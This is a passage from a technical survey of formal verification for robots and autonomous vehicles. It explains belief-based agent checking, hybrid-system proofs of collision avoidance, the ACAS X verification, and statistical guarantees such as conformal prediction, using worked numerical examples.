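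Dennis and colleagues accept that their guarantees are "about the autonomous system's decisions, not about its external effects". They argue that nobody can prove for certain what a robot will bring about in the real world. Any apparent proof depends on a model of the world, whose assumptions may be hidden so deep in its code that even its builders overlook them. Their own method requires anyone who wants a conclusion about the world to state the assumptions in the theorem.

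This is a good defence of the method as one part of a safety argument. AJPF tries false perceptions as well as true ones, so its results about decisions hold even when the sensors are wrong. If the car hits the lorry, investigators can largely rule out that it accelerated despite believing there was danger, and concentrate on the radar and the software that interprets it. Fisher and colleagues suggest that regulators use such proofs as evidence when certifying a system. A regulator would reasonably want to know that an autonomous aircraft won't do anything it believes would break the rules of the air, even if that doesn't settle whether the aircraft is safe.

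The method makes only some of its assumptions visible, though, and others remain in the code that stands in for the environment. In the satellite study, Dennis and colleagues treated the agent's reasoning as instantaneous, so its perceptions could change only when it acted. They state this condition in their paper, but it doesn't appear in the theorems. The list of perceptions is also an assumption. AJPF won't test how the agent responds to a variable the designers didn't think of.

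An explicit assumption can still be hard to check. On a robot with a camera, the one-line assumption "correct sensors" would rule out every possible error in perception. The agent can't be relied on to notice such errors itself. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, these agents check new perceptions for conflicts with their existing beliefs. That check may catch a sensor reading that contradicts what the agent already believes, but not a sensor that is consistently wrong.

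Belief-based verification needs few environmental assumptions (φ, in Russell and colleagues' terms) because its requirements (ψ) are about the agent's own decisions. If ψ mentions people or lorries, verification needs more assumptions about the environment.

### Why neural controllers are different

AJPF tests whether an agent believes something by looking in its list of beliefs and applying any rules for deriving further ones. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has no such list. It may respond to a pedestrian, but none of its millions of learned numbers is labelled "pedestrian ahead", so a checker has nothing to look up. Researchers can train a second model to estimate from the network's internal activity whether it has detected a pedestrian. But those estimates can be wrong, so a proof that used them would also have to assume something about their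 accuracy.

The other obstacle is the number of possible inputs. AJPF can try all 16 combinations of the cruise control's perceptions, but even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has more than 10³⁰ possible versions.

Designers can avoid both problems by keeping the neural network out of the decisions they want to verify. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes that a belief-desire-intention agent make a robot's main decisions and that neural networks handle only narrower tasks, such as classifying images. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends a similar division for planners built on language models, in which the model may draft a plan but explicit rules determine whether the system adopts it.

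This division has drawbacks. Farrell and colleagues observe that systems based on explicit rules are often easier to verify, but learned systems typically scale better to complex tasks. Someone also has to express the safety requirement in terms of beliefs and actions. Benjumea and colleagues think this is often feasible at nuclear sites, where operations are tightly constrained, but may not be elsewhere. A rule about stopping near obstacles can be written as a single plan. Farrell and colleagues give a harder example, a robot that should be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

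## Proofs for every environment within stated bounds

The cruise-control agent in the last section took its safe-distance rule from a proof about how cars move. Such a proof covers what happens on the road as well as what the agent decides. Nobody can predict what other drivers will do, so the proof assumes limits, such as a top speed for everything nearby, and covers every possible behaviour within them.

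### An obstacle that can do anything up to a top speed

A robot's computer decides in separate steps, while the robot and its surroundings move continuously. A hybrid system is a mathematical model that combines the two. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes these models as hybrid programs. They look like ordinary programs but can also contain differential equations, which describe how quantities such as position and speed change over time. Four operations leave room for what the modeller doesn't know:

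- `x := *` gives x any value.
- `?Q` checks condition Q and discards the run if Q is false.
- `α ∪ β` runs either α or β.
- `α*` repeats α any number of times.

One line then models an obstacle with unknown intentions: `v_o := *; ?(|v_o| ≤ V)`. The assignment allows any velocity, and the test discards runs in which the speed exceeds V. The obstacle might be a pedestrian, a dog or someone chasing the robot. It is nondeterministic, like the scheduler in seL4's specification, so nobody has to estimate how likely each movement is.

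Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this obstacle in a model of a robot that drives in curves across a flat floor. A simplified version for a robot on a straight line looks like this:

```
( v_o := *;  ?(|v_o| ≤ V);
  ( a := −b  ∪  (?(v = 0); a := 0)  ∪  (?safe; a := A) );
  t := 0;  { p′ = v, v′ = a, p_o′ = v_o, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε } )*
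```

The first line sets the obstacle's velocity. In the second, the robot chooses its acceleration, a. It may brake at rate b at any time, stay where it is if it has stopped, or accelerate at rate A if the condition "safe" holds. In the third, the robot and the obstacle move for up to ε seconds, the maximum time between the robot's decisions. The star at the end repeats the cycle.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for stating what such a program guarantees. The formula P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α. Platzer compares it to the Hoare triple {P} α {Q}. Since the motion in the third line may stop at any instant, "after every run" covers every instant of the motion. The formula P → ⟨α⟩Q means that if P is true at the start, at least one run of α ends with Q true.

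Most of the environmental assumptions (φ, in Russell and colleagues' terms) are written into the program. If an obstacle moves faster than V, the test discards that run, so the proof doesn't cover it. The equation v′ = a contains the assumption that the brakes deliver b, and the limit t ≤ ε contains the assumption that the computer is never late.

The proof relies on a loop invariant, as Hoare's proof about division did. For moving obstacles, the invariant is that whenever the robot is moving, its distance from the obstacle is more than v²/2b + Vv/b. Mitsch and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that every cycle preserves this condition. For the continuous part, they proved facts that stay true throughout the motion, so they didn't have to solve the equations. For example, after t seconds the obstacle is still inside a square that extends tV each way from its starting point.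 V, b, A and ε are symbols in the proof, so the result holds for every value they could have.

### The distance a robot must keep

The condition "safe" in the program is a minimum distance, which Mitsch and colleagues built from separate terms. The terms are easiest to understand when a robot and an obstacle are heading straight for each other.

The robot first needs room to brake. Braking from speed v at rate b takes v²/2b metres. The robot may also have just begun accelerating at rate A, and it can't switch to braking for up to ε seconds. In that time it travels εv + Aε²/2 metres and gains speed, which makes the braking distance longer. The delay and the extra braking together add (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv) metres.

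If the obstacle can move, it may approach for as long as the robot is still moving. The robot takes ε + (v + Aε)/b seconds to stop, so the obstacle can cover V times that many metres. The obstacle may also need room to stop. If it reacts within τ seconds and then brakes at a rate of at least b_o, it needs up to τV + V²/(2b_o) metres.

As an example, take a robot moving at 1 metre per second that can accelerate or brake at 1 metre per second every second and takes up to 0.05 seconds to react. The obstacle brakes at the same rate and reacts within 0.5 seconds. The distances, in metres, depend on the obstacle's top speed:

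| Term | V = 1 m/s | V = 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's braking | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Robot's reaction delay | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obstacle's approach | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Obstacle's own stopping distance | 1.00 | 3.00 |

The guarantee the designers want determines how many of these terms the robot must allow for. Static safety means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle, and it needs only the first two terms, about 0.60 metres. Passive safety means the robot never touches any obstacle while the robot is moving. This takes 1.70 metres if obstacles move at up to 1 metre per second. Passive friendly safety also leaves the obstacle enough room to stop once the robot has stopped, which takes 2.70 metres.

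The theorem covers only people who move no faster than V. Suppose the designers set V to 1 metre per second and somebody runs at the robot at 2 metres per second. Passive safety would need a distance of 2.80 metres, but the robot has kept only 1.70 metres. In the worst case they collide after about 0.6 seconds, with the robot still moving at about half a metre per second.

Mitsch and colleagues extended the proof to robots with imperfect sensors and brakes. If the robot's estimate of its own position can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the required distance grows by 10 centimetres. Unreliable brakes can increase the required distance far more. On the wet leaves described earlier, the delivery robot's brakes gave only a third of the expected deceleration. If the robot in the table had to allow for the same loss, passive safety at V = 1 would need about 4.9 metres instead of 1.70, because the robot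 would travel farther while braking and the obstacle would have more time to approach.

### Who is to blame for a collision?

Passive safety places no requirements on a robot while it is standing still. Suppose a robot stops on a cycle path just before a cyclist reaches it, and the cyclist rides into the robot. The robot has met its specification because it wasn't moving when they collided, even though it stopped where the cyclist had no chance of avoiding it.

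Under passive friendly safety, this would be the robot's failure, provided the cyclist's speed, brakes and reactions were within the assumed limits. If the cyclist had enough room to stop but was looking at a phone, the robot would again have met its specification. The physics of the crash doesn't determine which rule is right. Mitsch and colleagues describe a safe robot as one that is never to blame for a collision, so somebody has to decide what the robot is to blame for before anyone can prove it safe. That decision belongs in the requirements, ψ. It also affects the assumptions, because a robot can leave a cyclist room to stop only if its designers assume something about the cyclist's brakes.

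Mitsch and colleagues also define a version for robots with a limited field of view. The robot is responsible only for obstacles it can see, and it must always be able to stop within the visible area. An obstacle that comes from outside that area is responsible for avoiding the robot. This division of responsibility would suit a road with lanes, where drivers expect to watch the car in front, better than a playground.

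A robot that never moves satisfies all of these requirements. To show that their robot could be useful as well as safe, Mitsch and colleagues proved that it has a way to cross an intersection when another vehicle crosses its path. They had to assume a *minimum* speed for the other vehicle, since one that parked in the intersection could block the robot forever. An upper limit on speed is enough to prove that the robot doesn't hit anything, but making progress usually requires some cooperation from others.

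### Collision avoidance between aircraft

Large passenger aircraft carry a system that advises the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to succeed this system. ACAS X chooses among 16 vertical advisories, such as "do not climb", by looking up scores in a very large table. Its designers computed the table from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, weighing the risk of a collision against the disruption of unnecessary advisories.

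Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the development team to check this table. They wanted to rule out near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their proof assumes that:

- the other aircraft, known as the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed;
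- the aircraft with ACAS X doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed;
- ACAS X knows the positions and velocities of both aircraft exactly;
- the pilot starts to follow an advisory within a fixed time and changes vertical speed at no less than a stated rate, usually a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

The table was too large to verify directly, so they worked out a safe region for each advisory, the set of intruder positions from which a near-collision is impossible if the pilot complies. For an advisory to climb, they traced the path of a pilot who complies as weakly as the rules allow. Every other compliant path is at or above that one, so an intruder far enough below it is safe. They proved in KeYmaera that the regions are correct, then compared them with the table's advice at all 648.6 billion grid points.

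With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, there were two kinds of points among the 97.7% where the table's advice could not be improved: those where its advice was provably safe and those where no advisory was. The 97.7% is therefore not a safety rate. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was.

In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute while an intruder 1,200 feet above it descends at the same rate. If both continued, they would pass through the same altitude well before they came close horizontally. But the pilot follows the table's advisory not to climb, so the aircraft levels off and has a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was a poor estimate of horizontal timing, which the developers then worked to improve.

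Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms, because the proof assumed that the pilot would follow one advisory forever, while ACAS X can issue a new one every second. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) therefore accepted an advisory if a later one could still correct it. This cut the counterexamples from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot delays and accelerations. Some of those remaining may also be harmless, because the paper's safety conditions are sufficient but not always necessary.

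They also report that the ACAS X team had independently found one type of bad advice through simulation, so the proof wasn't the only way to find such faults. They regard their comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. They hadn't checked the scores that ACAS X calculates in flight for situations between the grid points.

### Two pilots who may get in each other's way

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious weakness, because the intruder's pilot is probably trying to avoid a collision too. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the older avoidance system and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

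*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces the straight-flying intruder with a second player in a game. Each pilot chooses a vertical acceleration. The intruder's acceleration can't exceed a limit, c, but can change any number of times. The pilot with ACAS X has to choose first, because the system tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration. A proof has to show that this pilot has a winning strategy, meaning a way to avoid a near-collision whatever the intruder does.

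The pilot's winning strategy is to accelerate harder than the older proof required. Suppose that proof required an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, and the intruder can also manage a quarter. The pilot then accelerates at half of gravity. In the worst case, the intruder accelerates in the same direction, and the pilot's acceleration relative to the intruder is still the required quarter of gravity. The older safe regions therefore still apply. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved results for an intruder that changes how fast the two aircraft approach each other horizontally.

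The new proof allows the intruder to do much more, but it requires more of the pilot. The older proof showed that every response that complied with the advisory was safe, while the theorem for the game shows only that a safe response exists. If the pilot accelerates at only a quarter of gravity and the intruder does the same in the same direction, the distance between them grows no faster than it would have without the manoeuvre. The strategy also works only if the pilot's aircraft can outperform the intruder. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that no such proof is possible against an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

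### Computing everything that could happen

Reachability analysis is another way to cover every behaviour within stated bounds. A tool starts with a set of possible states, such as all the positions and speeds a car might have given the errors in its sensors. It calculates every state that could follow within a certain time and checks whether any of them is unsafe. Exact sets are usually too hard to compute, so the tool encloses them in simpler shapes that are slightly too large. If the enlarged sets contain no collision, the real system can't have one, as long as the model is right.

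In the example above, the robot can travel 0.60 metres before it stops, and an obstacle can travel 1.10 metres in that time. If the areas they could reach don't overlap, the robot is passively safe. A theorem prover turns this into a formula that holds for every speed and braking rate. Reachability tools usually work with particular numbers over a limited time, but they need less human guidance, and a fast one can repeat the calculation while the robot is moving. They can also handle some controllers that are hard to describe with a short formula. For example, *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposes the neural-network version of the collision-avoidance system for drones as a test problem for verifying a controller together with the aircraft it steers.

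### What counts as reasonable driving

On a busy motorway, a car with vehicles on every side can't avoid a collision if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, used this example in 2017 to argue that no one can guarantee that a self-driving car will never be in an accident. They proposed instead a set of rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, meant to ensure that the car never causes one.

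The rules put numbers on what a car may reasonably expect of others. The best known is for following another car. The car behind must assume that the one in front could brake at a rate of up to b_max at any moment. The car behind might then accelerate at a rate of up to a for a response time ρ before braking at a rate of at least b_min. If the car behind is moving at v and the one in front at v_f, the minimum gap is:

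vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop. The last is the distance the front car travels while stopping. Suppose both cars are moving at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. With a response time of 1 second, acceleration of up to 2 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front one, the gap is 56.5 metres.

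If the front car runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, it doesn't travel the distance in the last term. The rear car would then need 81.5 metres, so a driver who kept the required gap could still crash. The rules don't require a following car to allow for such an abrupt stop. Similar rules cover cutting in, right of way and pedestrians who might be hidden behind parked cars.

As with passive safety, the guarantee depends on a decision about blame. Here the decision also sets the numerical bounds, which physics alone can't determine. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should help choose them. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the kinds of assumption a self-driving car's safety model should make about other road users but doesn't fix the values.

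### Are the bounds always too wide or too narrow?

An obvious objection to all these methods is that in ordinary traffic, as on the delivery robot's pavement, wide bounds make almost every action look dangerous, and somebody will soon break narrow ones. The figures for the ground robot support this objection.

Mitsch and colleagues calculated how fast their robot could safely drive with only 0.25 metres of clearance, as in a doorway. With the acceleration, braking and delay used above, the limit was 0.61 metres per second if obstacles never moved, and 0.12 if they might move at up to 1 metre per second. If obstacles might move at 2.5 metres per second, a gentle jog, by their formula the robot could not safely set off at all. Yet an assumed maximum of 1 metre per second is already too low for people, who typically walk at about 1.4.

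Some of this caution comes from the mathematics and can be removed without assuming anything more about other people. For example, a robot driving in a tight circle may cover 4 metres in a second without getting more than 0.64 metres from where it started. Mitsch and colleagues' first formula would make it keep clear of everything within 4 metres. A later version accounts for the curve and lets the robot drive much closer to obstacles. Similarly, most of the false alarms about ACAS X disappeared once the proof allowed for later advisories.

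Designers can also use different limits for different obstacles. Mitsch and colleagues proved a version of their theorem in which every obstacle has its own top speed, so the robot can pass close to a wall while keeping well away from a cyclist. This helps a lot in a building with many walls and few people. But the robot has to identify what kind of obstacle each one is, and if its perception component mistakes a person standing still for a pillar, the proof will use a top speed of zero for someone who may be about to walk.

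Where neither of these is enough, designers can narrow what the robot is responsible for, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, or replace fixed limits with probabilities estimated from data. They can also derive monitors from the proof to check during operation whether its limits still hold. However, a monitor may detect a violation too late. If it detects someone running at 2 metres per second when they are already 1.70 metres away, the robot no longer has room to stop.

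The objection is therefore strongest where people and machines share a small space. It is much weaker for aircraft, which have more room and can't accelerate beyond known physical limits. These physical bounds are rarely wrong if engineers know the type of aircraft. A rule that pedestrians don't run, or that pilots respond within 5 seconds, describes habits, which people can break at any time. Many proofs need both physical and behavioural bounds, and the behavioural ones are the first to check when deciding how far to trust a proof.

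When a bound turns out to be wrong, engineers have to change the model and prove it safe again. Current research is reducing this work. In the ACAS X work, people derived the boundaries of the safe regions by hand. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) presents a method for generating such boundaries automatically from an object's shape and planned path. Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, show how to carry a safety proof over from one version of a hybrid program to the next, with ACAS X as one of their examples. If every behaviour of the new version was already possible in the old one, the old proof still applies. This works well when engineers make a controller more specific, for instance by replacing "accelerate or brake" with an exact rule. It doesn't help directly when they raise an obstacle's top speed in the model,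 because this adds behaviour that the old proof didn't cover. They have to prove that part again, and the robot will probably have to keep a greater distance or drive more slowly.

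## Guarantees built on a model learned from data

A fixed bound, such as a top speed for pedestrians, covers everything that might happen, regardless of how often it happens. If engineers instead use a frequency estimated from trials, the guarantee has to allow for error in that estimate.

### How far to trust 1,000 trial steps

Suppose a walking robot slipped in 10 of 1,000 trial steps, which gives an estimated slip rate of 1%. A mission takes 20 steps and fails if the robot slips even once. If the steps are independent, the estimated probability of completing a mission is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

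The true slip rate could be higher. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, gives a margin of error of √(ln(2/δ)/2n), where n is the number of trials and δ is the accepted chance that the interval misses the true rate. For 1,000 trials and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the slip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 5.3%, and the chance of failure could be as high as 66%.

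Much of that width comes from the formula. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) explains that Hoeffding's margin is the same whatever proportion the engineers observed, which makes it a poor choice for probabilities near 0 or 1. The width of the Clopper-Pearson interval, often called exact, depends on the observed count. Its upper limit is the slip rate at which 10 or fewer slips in 1,000 steps would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which 10 or more slips would have that chance.

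| Method | Slip rate per step | Chance that a mission fails |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1% | 18% |
| 95% Hoeffding interval | 0 to 5.3% | 0 to 66% |
| 95% exact interval | 0.48% to 1.83% | 9% to 31% |

Under Hoeffding's formula, it would take about 27,000 trial steps to bring the upper limit down to 1.83%. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) combined better intervals with knowledge of how a model's states connect, and reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 100.

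The 95% means that if many teams each ran 1,000 trials and calculated an interval, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true slip rate. A single team can't tell whether its own interval does.

### When the robot has choices

A Markov decision process models a system that makes choices with uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each possible next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the probabilities are known exactly, a model checker can find a policy that gives the best chance of reaching a goal and calculate that chance.

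An interval Markov decision process gives each probability a lower and an upper limit instead of a single value. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the analysis as a game. The robot picks an action, and then an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks the probabilities within the limits that are worst for the robot. If V(s) is the worst-case chance of completing the mission from state s, then

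V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over permitted P of Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Robust value iteration starts with V equal to 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, then applies the formula to every other state repeatedly until the values settle.

Finding the worst-case probabilities for a step takes only sorting and subtraction. Suppose a robot's step succeeds with a probability of 80% to 97%, stalls with 2% to 15% and ends in a slip with 1% to 4%. The robot's chance of completing the mission is 0.9 after a success, 0.6 after a stall and 0 after a slip. Each outcome first gets its lower limit, which accounts for 83% of the probability. The remaining 17% goes to the worst outcomes first, up to their upper limits. This raises slips to 4% and stalls to 15%, leaving 1% for success, which ends up at 81%. The worst-case chance of completing the mission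 is then 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.6, or about 0.82.

Planning for the worst case favours the options engineers have tested most. Suppose the walking robot could take a shortcut on which it has made 50 trial steps without a slip. The estimated slip rate there is zero, but the exact interval extends to 7.1%. At that rate, the robot would have a 77% chance of failure over 20 steps. It takes the older route, where it has slipped ten times, because the upper limit there is only 1.83%.

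The intervals also allow each probability to vary independently of the others. In reality, the probabilities can be linked, since rain would make every pavement slippery at once. Ignoring these links keeps the bound valid but may make it more pessimistic than necessary. Suilen and colleagues report that evaluating a policy becomes NP-hard in general once the links are included, so large models may be impractical to solve.

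The more uncertain probabilities a model has, the more likely it is that at least one of their intervals is wrong. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses the standard remedy, which is to divide the accepted error probability among all the transitions (the possible moves from one state to another). With 100 uncertain transitions and a total error probability of 5%, each interval may have only a 0.05% chance of being wrong. In the slip example, the guarantee then covers the whole model, and Hoeffding's margin widens modestly, from 4.3 to 6.4 percentage points.

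### Probably approximately correct

Guarantees of this kind are called probably approximately correct (PAC). With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, the calculated answer is within a stated distance ε of the true one. Russell and colleagues objected that most such bounds covered unrealistically simple settings and even then needed prohibitively large samples.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) makes progress on the second complaint, with a method that needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. It also identifies a mistake in most earlier work. The usual procedure collects data, calculates an interval and, if the interval is too wide, collects more data and recalculates. Each attempt used the full 5% error allowance, as if it were the only one. Kueffner and colleagues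 compare this to repeating an experiment until the result "looks right". They prove that, with common types of interval and a small enough error allowance δ, someone who keeps checking forever is certain to eventually get an interval that excludes the true value, for at least some true probabilities.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain the true value. Engineers can therefore look at the result after every sample and stop whenever they like.

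Samples alone can't rule out an event they don't contain. If the robot had made all 1,000 trial steps without slipping, the exact interval would still allow a slip rate of up to 0.37%, and so up to a 7% chance of failure in 20 steps. A robot that walks indefinitely will eventually slip if its slip rate is above zero. Kueffner and colleagues therefore assume that the possible transitions are known in advance or that none has a probability below a stated minimum. They show that PAC guarantees for missions with no time limit are impossible in general without one of these assumptions.

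### Conformal prediction

A delivery robot may use a neural network to predict where a pedestrian will walk. Engineers can put a bound on the network's errors without modelling either the network or the pedestrian. The technique is conformal prediction, and Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in robotics. The procedure is short:

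1. Record K encounters with pedestrians that played no part in training the network.
2. Give each encounter a score, for example the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. Call this score C.
4. Plan a route that stays safe even if the pedestrian is anywhere within C of the predicted path.

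With 99 encounters and a δ of 5%, C is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 metres, the next pedestrian will stay within 0.8 metres of the predicted path with a probability of at least 95%.

This works if the encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th, so it has a 95% chance of being in the first 95. This requires no assumptions about the network, so the guarantee holds even if the network is bad, although C will then be large and the robot cautious.

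The procedure needs at least (1 − δ)/δ encounters, which is 19 for a 95% guarantee, 999 for 99.9%, and 999,999 for a failure rate of at most one in a million. With fewer encounters, C is infinite. Direct estimates of crash rates in deployed fleets need similarly large amounts of data.

The 95% is an average over possible sets of recorded encounters as well as over new pedestrians. With 99 recorded encounters, the true coverage of a particular C typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. To be 95% confident that their own C covers at least 95% of pedestrians, engineers need more than 600 encounters by the simplest formula in the survey. Lindemann and colleagues tested the basic version on a simulated robot with noisy sensors, repeating the experiment 500 times for each amount of data. The bound held in 96.3% of the experiments with 100 recordings, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with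 1,000. These differences from 95% are about what chance would produce.

A bound that holds on average can still fail often for one group. If a tenth of pedestrians are children, a bound that covers 99% of adults and 60% of children still covers 95% overall. Lindemann and colleagues note that a separate guarantee for every possible input is impossible without further assumptions. Engineers can calibrate for children separately, but only if they think to do so and record enough children.

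### Learning how a machine moves

The proofs about braking robots and climbing aircraft started from equations of motion, but for many machines nobody has accurate equations. Engineers can fit a model to recorded motion and treat its error as an extra disturbance, much as the ground-robot proof added 10 centimetres for a position error of that size. However, in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) report that the gap between a fitted model and the real system is still hard to quantify. They concentrate on methods that go directly from data to a proof.

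Many of these methods look for a barrier certificate, a function of the system's state that is low at every starting state, high at every unsafe state and never increases as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one. Without equations for how the system moves, engineers can check the "never increases" condition only at states where they have measured what happens next, and they need some other reason to believe it holds everywhere else.

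One reason is statistical. In the scenario approach, engineers test independently chosen random states and find a certificate that works at all of them. Samari and colleagues give a sufficient number of samples:

N ≥ (2/ε₁)(ln(1/ε₂) + v + 1)

Here ε₁ is the proportion of states where the condition may fail, ε₂ is the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and v is the number of adjustable values in the certificate. With ten such values, about 2,800 samples give 95% confidence that the condition fails in at most 1% of states. Reducing the chance of error to one in ten billion takes only about 6,800 samples, but reducing the failures to 0.1% of states at 95% confidence takes 28,000. A small proportion of states can still affect many missions. If the 1% includes the bottom of a ramp that the robot uses every day, the robot will pass through the unproved region every day.

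Smoothness gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of at least 0.2 at every point on a grid, no state is more than 0.05 from a grid point, and the margin changes by at most 3 per unit of distance, a limit called a Lipschitz constant. The margin can then shrink by at most 0.15 between a grid point and any nearby state, so the condition holds everywhere. If the motion itself isn't random, this guarantee involves no probability. But a grid with 20 points per variable needs 400 measurements for two variables and 64 million for six. There is also no Lipschitz constant for abrupt changes, such as the sudden drop in a robot's grip when it steps from dry paving onto ice.

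Most of this data is unnecessary if the form of the equations is known. If a system is linear and the measurements are free of noise, one sufficiently varied recording determines its behaviour exactly. For a system with four state variables and two inputs, six time steps could be enough. The guarantee then depends on the system being linear.

Samari and colleagues consider the scenario and smoothness methods mainly suitable for simulators, because both require restarting the system many times from chosen states. Engineers who use a simulator still have to bound how much the real machine differs from it.

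### When the data don't match the street

All of these guarantees assume something about how the engineers collected the data. The walking robot's guarantee assumed that each step is an independent trial. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) makes the same assumption, which follows from the Markov property if the model has the right states. But suppose the 1,000 steps came from 50 missions of 20 steps, and all ten slips happened in one mission, on a patch of moss. The observed mission failure rate would then be 2%, whereas treating the steps as independent would predict 18%. Dependence can also hide danger, because 1,000 steps taken on one dry afternoon are closer to a single observation of the weather.

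Counting missions instead of steps avoids part of this problem, because the missions must be independent of each other but the steps within them need not be. If 8 of the 50 missions had included a slip, the exact interval for mission failure would be 7% to 29%, about as narrow as the interval calculated from steps. The delivery robot's conformal scores avoid the problem in the same way, because each encounter contributes only its largest error.

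More data doesn't help if the model leaves out an important variable. Suppose the robot slips on 0.2% of dry steps and 9% of wet ones, and one trial step in eleven was wet. The overall slip rate is 1%, as before. A million more trials with the same mix of wet and dry steps would narrow the interval around 1%, but on a wet day the robot would still fail about 85% of its missions. Adding wetness to the states would solve this if the robot can tell when the ground is wet.

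A Markov decision process assumes that the robot always knows its state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) drops this assumption. It uses trial data to put exact intervals on how often each state produces each observation, then blocks actions that could be unsafe given those intervals. It uses exact intervals instead of narrower ones that sometimes miss the true value, even though this makes the robot more cautious.

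Distribution shift invalidates an estimate that was correct when engineers made it. Lindemann and colleagues describe several ways to adapt conformal prediction to it. Robust methods assume a limit on the shift. If every event's probability on the street is within 3 percentage points of its probability in the recordings, a bound calibrated for 98% covers at least 95%. If the difference could be 5 points or more, no finite bound guarantees 95%. Weighted methods handle a change in how often each kind of situation occurs, if engineers know the size of the change and the probabilities of outcomes within each kind of situation stay the same. Adaptive methods assume almost nothing and enlarge the bound after each miss. But they guarantee coverage only on average over the long run, so the bound could be too small throughout the first icy week.

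Each of these remedies still requires engineers to find something out, such as the largest plausible shift. They can look for signs of a shift while the robot is working, but they can't determine from the original data how different next winter will be.

### People who react to the robot

Sometimes the robot causes the shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car and a pedestrian. Engineers record how people cross in front of a slow car, calculate an error bound and find that the car can safely drive faster. But people behave differently in front of a faster car, so the recordings no longer apply. New recordings would change the bound, which would change the driving again.

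Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid this circularity by limiting how much the driving plan changes at each step. They start with a margin large enough to be safe, perhaps 2 metres, and record how people respond. Suppose 95% of pedestrians stay within 1.2 metres of their predicted paths, and the planned change in driving could move anyone's path by at most another 0.3 metres. The car can then use a margin of 1.5 metres, collect new recordings and repeat the process. Each version of the driving plan has its own guarantee before the car uses it.

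The 0.3 metres comes from assuming that people's behaviour is Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in driving causes only a small change in where they walk. This seems doubtful at a kerb. If the vehicle approaches slightly faster, someone may wait instead of crossing, which changes their position by several metres. Engineers could choose a Lipschitz constant large enough to cover such decisions, but the margin might then never shrink.

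Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, also recalibrate repeatedly, but aim for a controller that causes no further shift. They prove that the process settles if each change in the safety margin causes a smaller change in the next one. In simulations with two or three moving agents, their method raised the success rate by up to 9.6% compared with other conformal methods. The simulated agents followed a known planning program, so the results are evidence about how agents of that kind react, not about how pedestrians do. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that proving such a process converges doesn't prove that the bound holds after each update, which matters if the robot is among people before the process has converged.

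### Systems that keep learning after release

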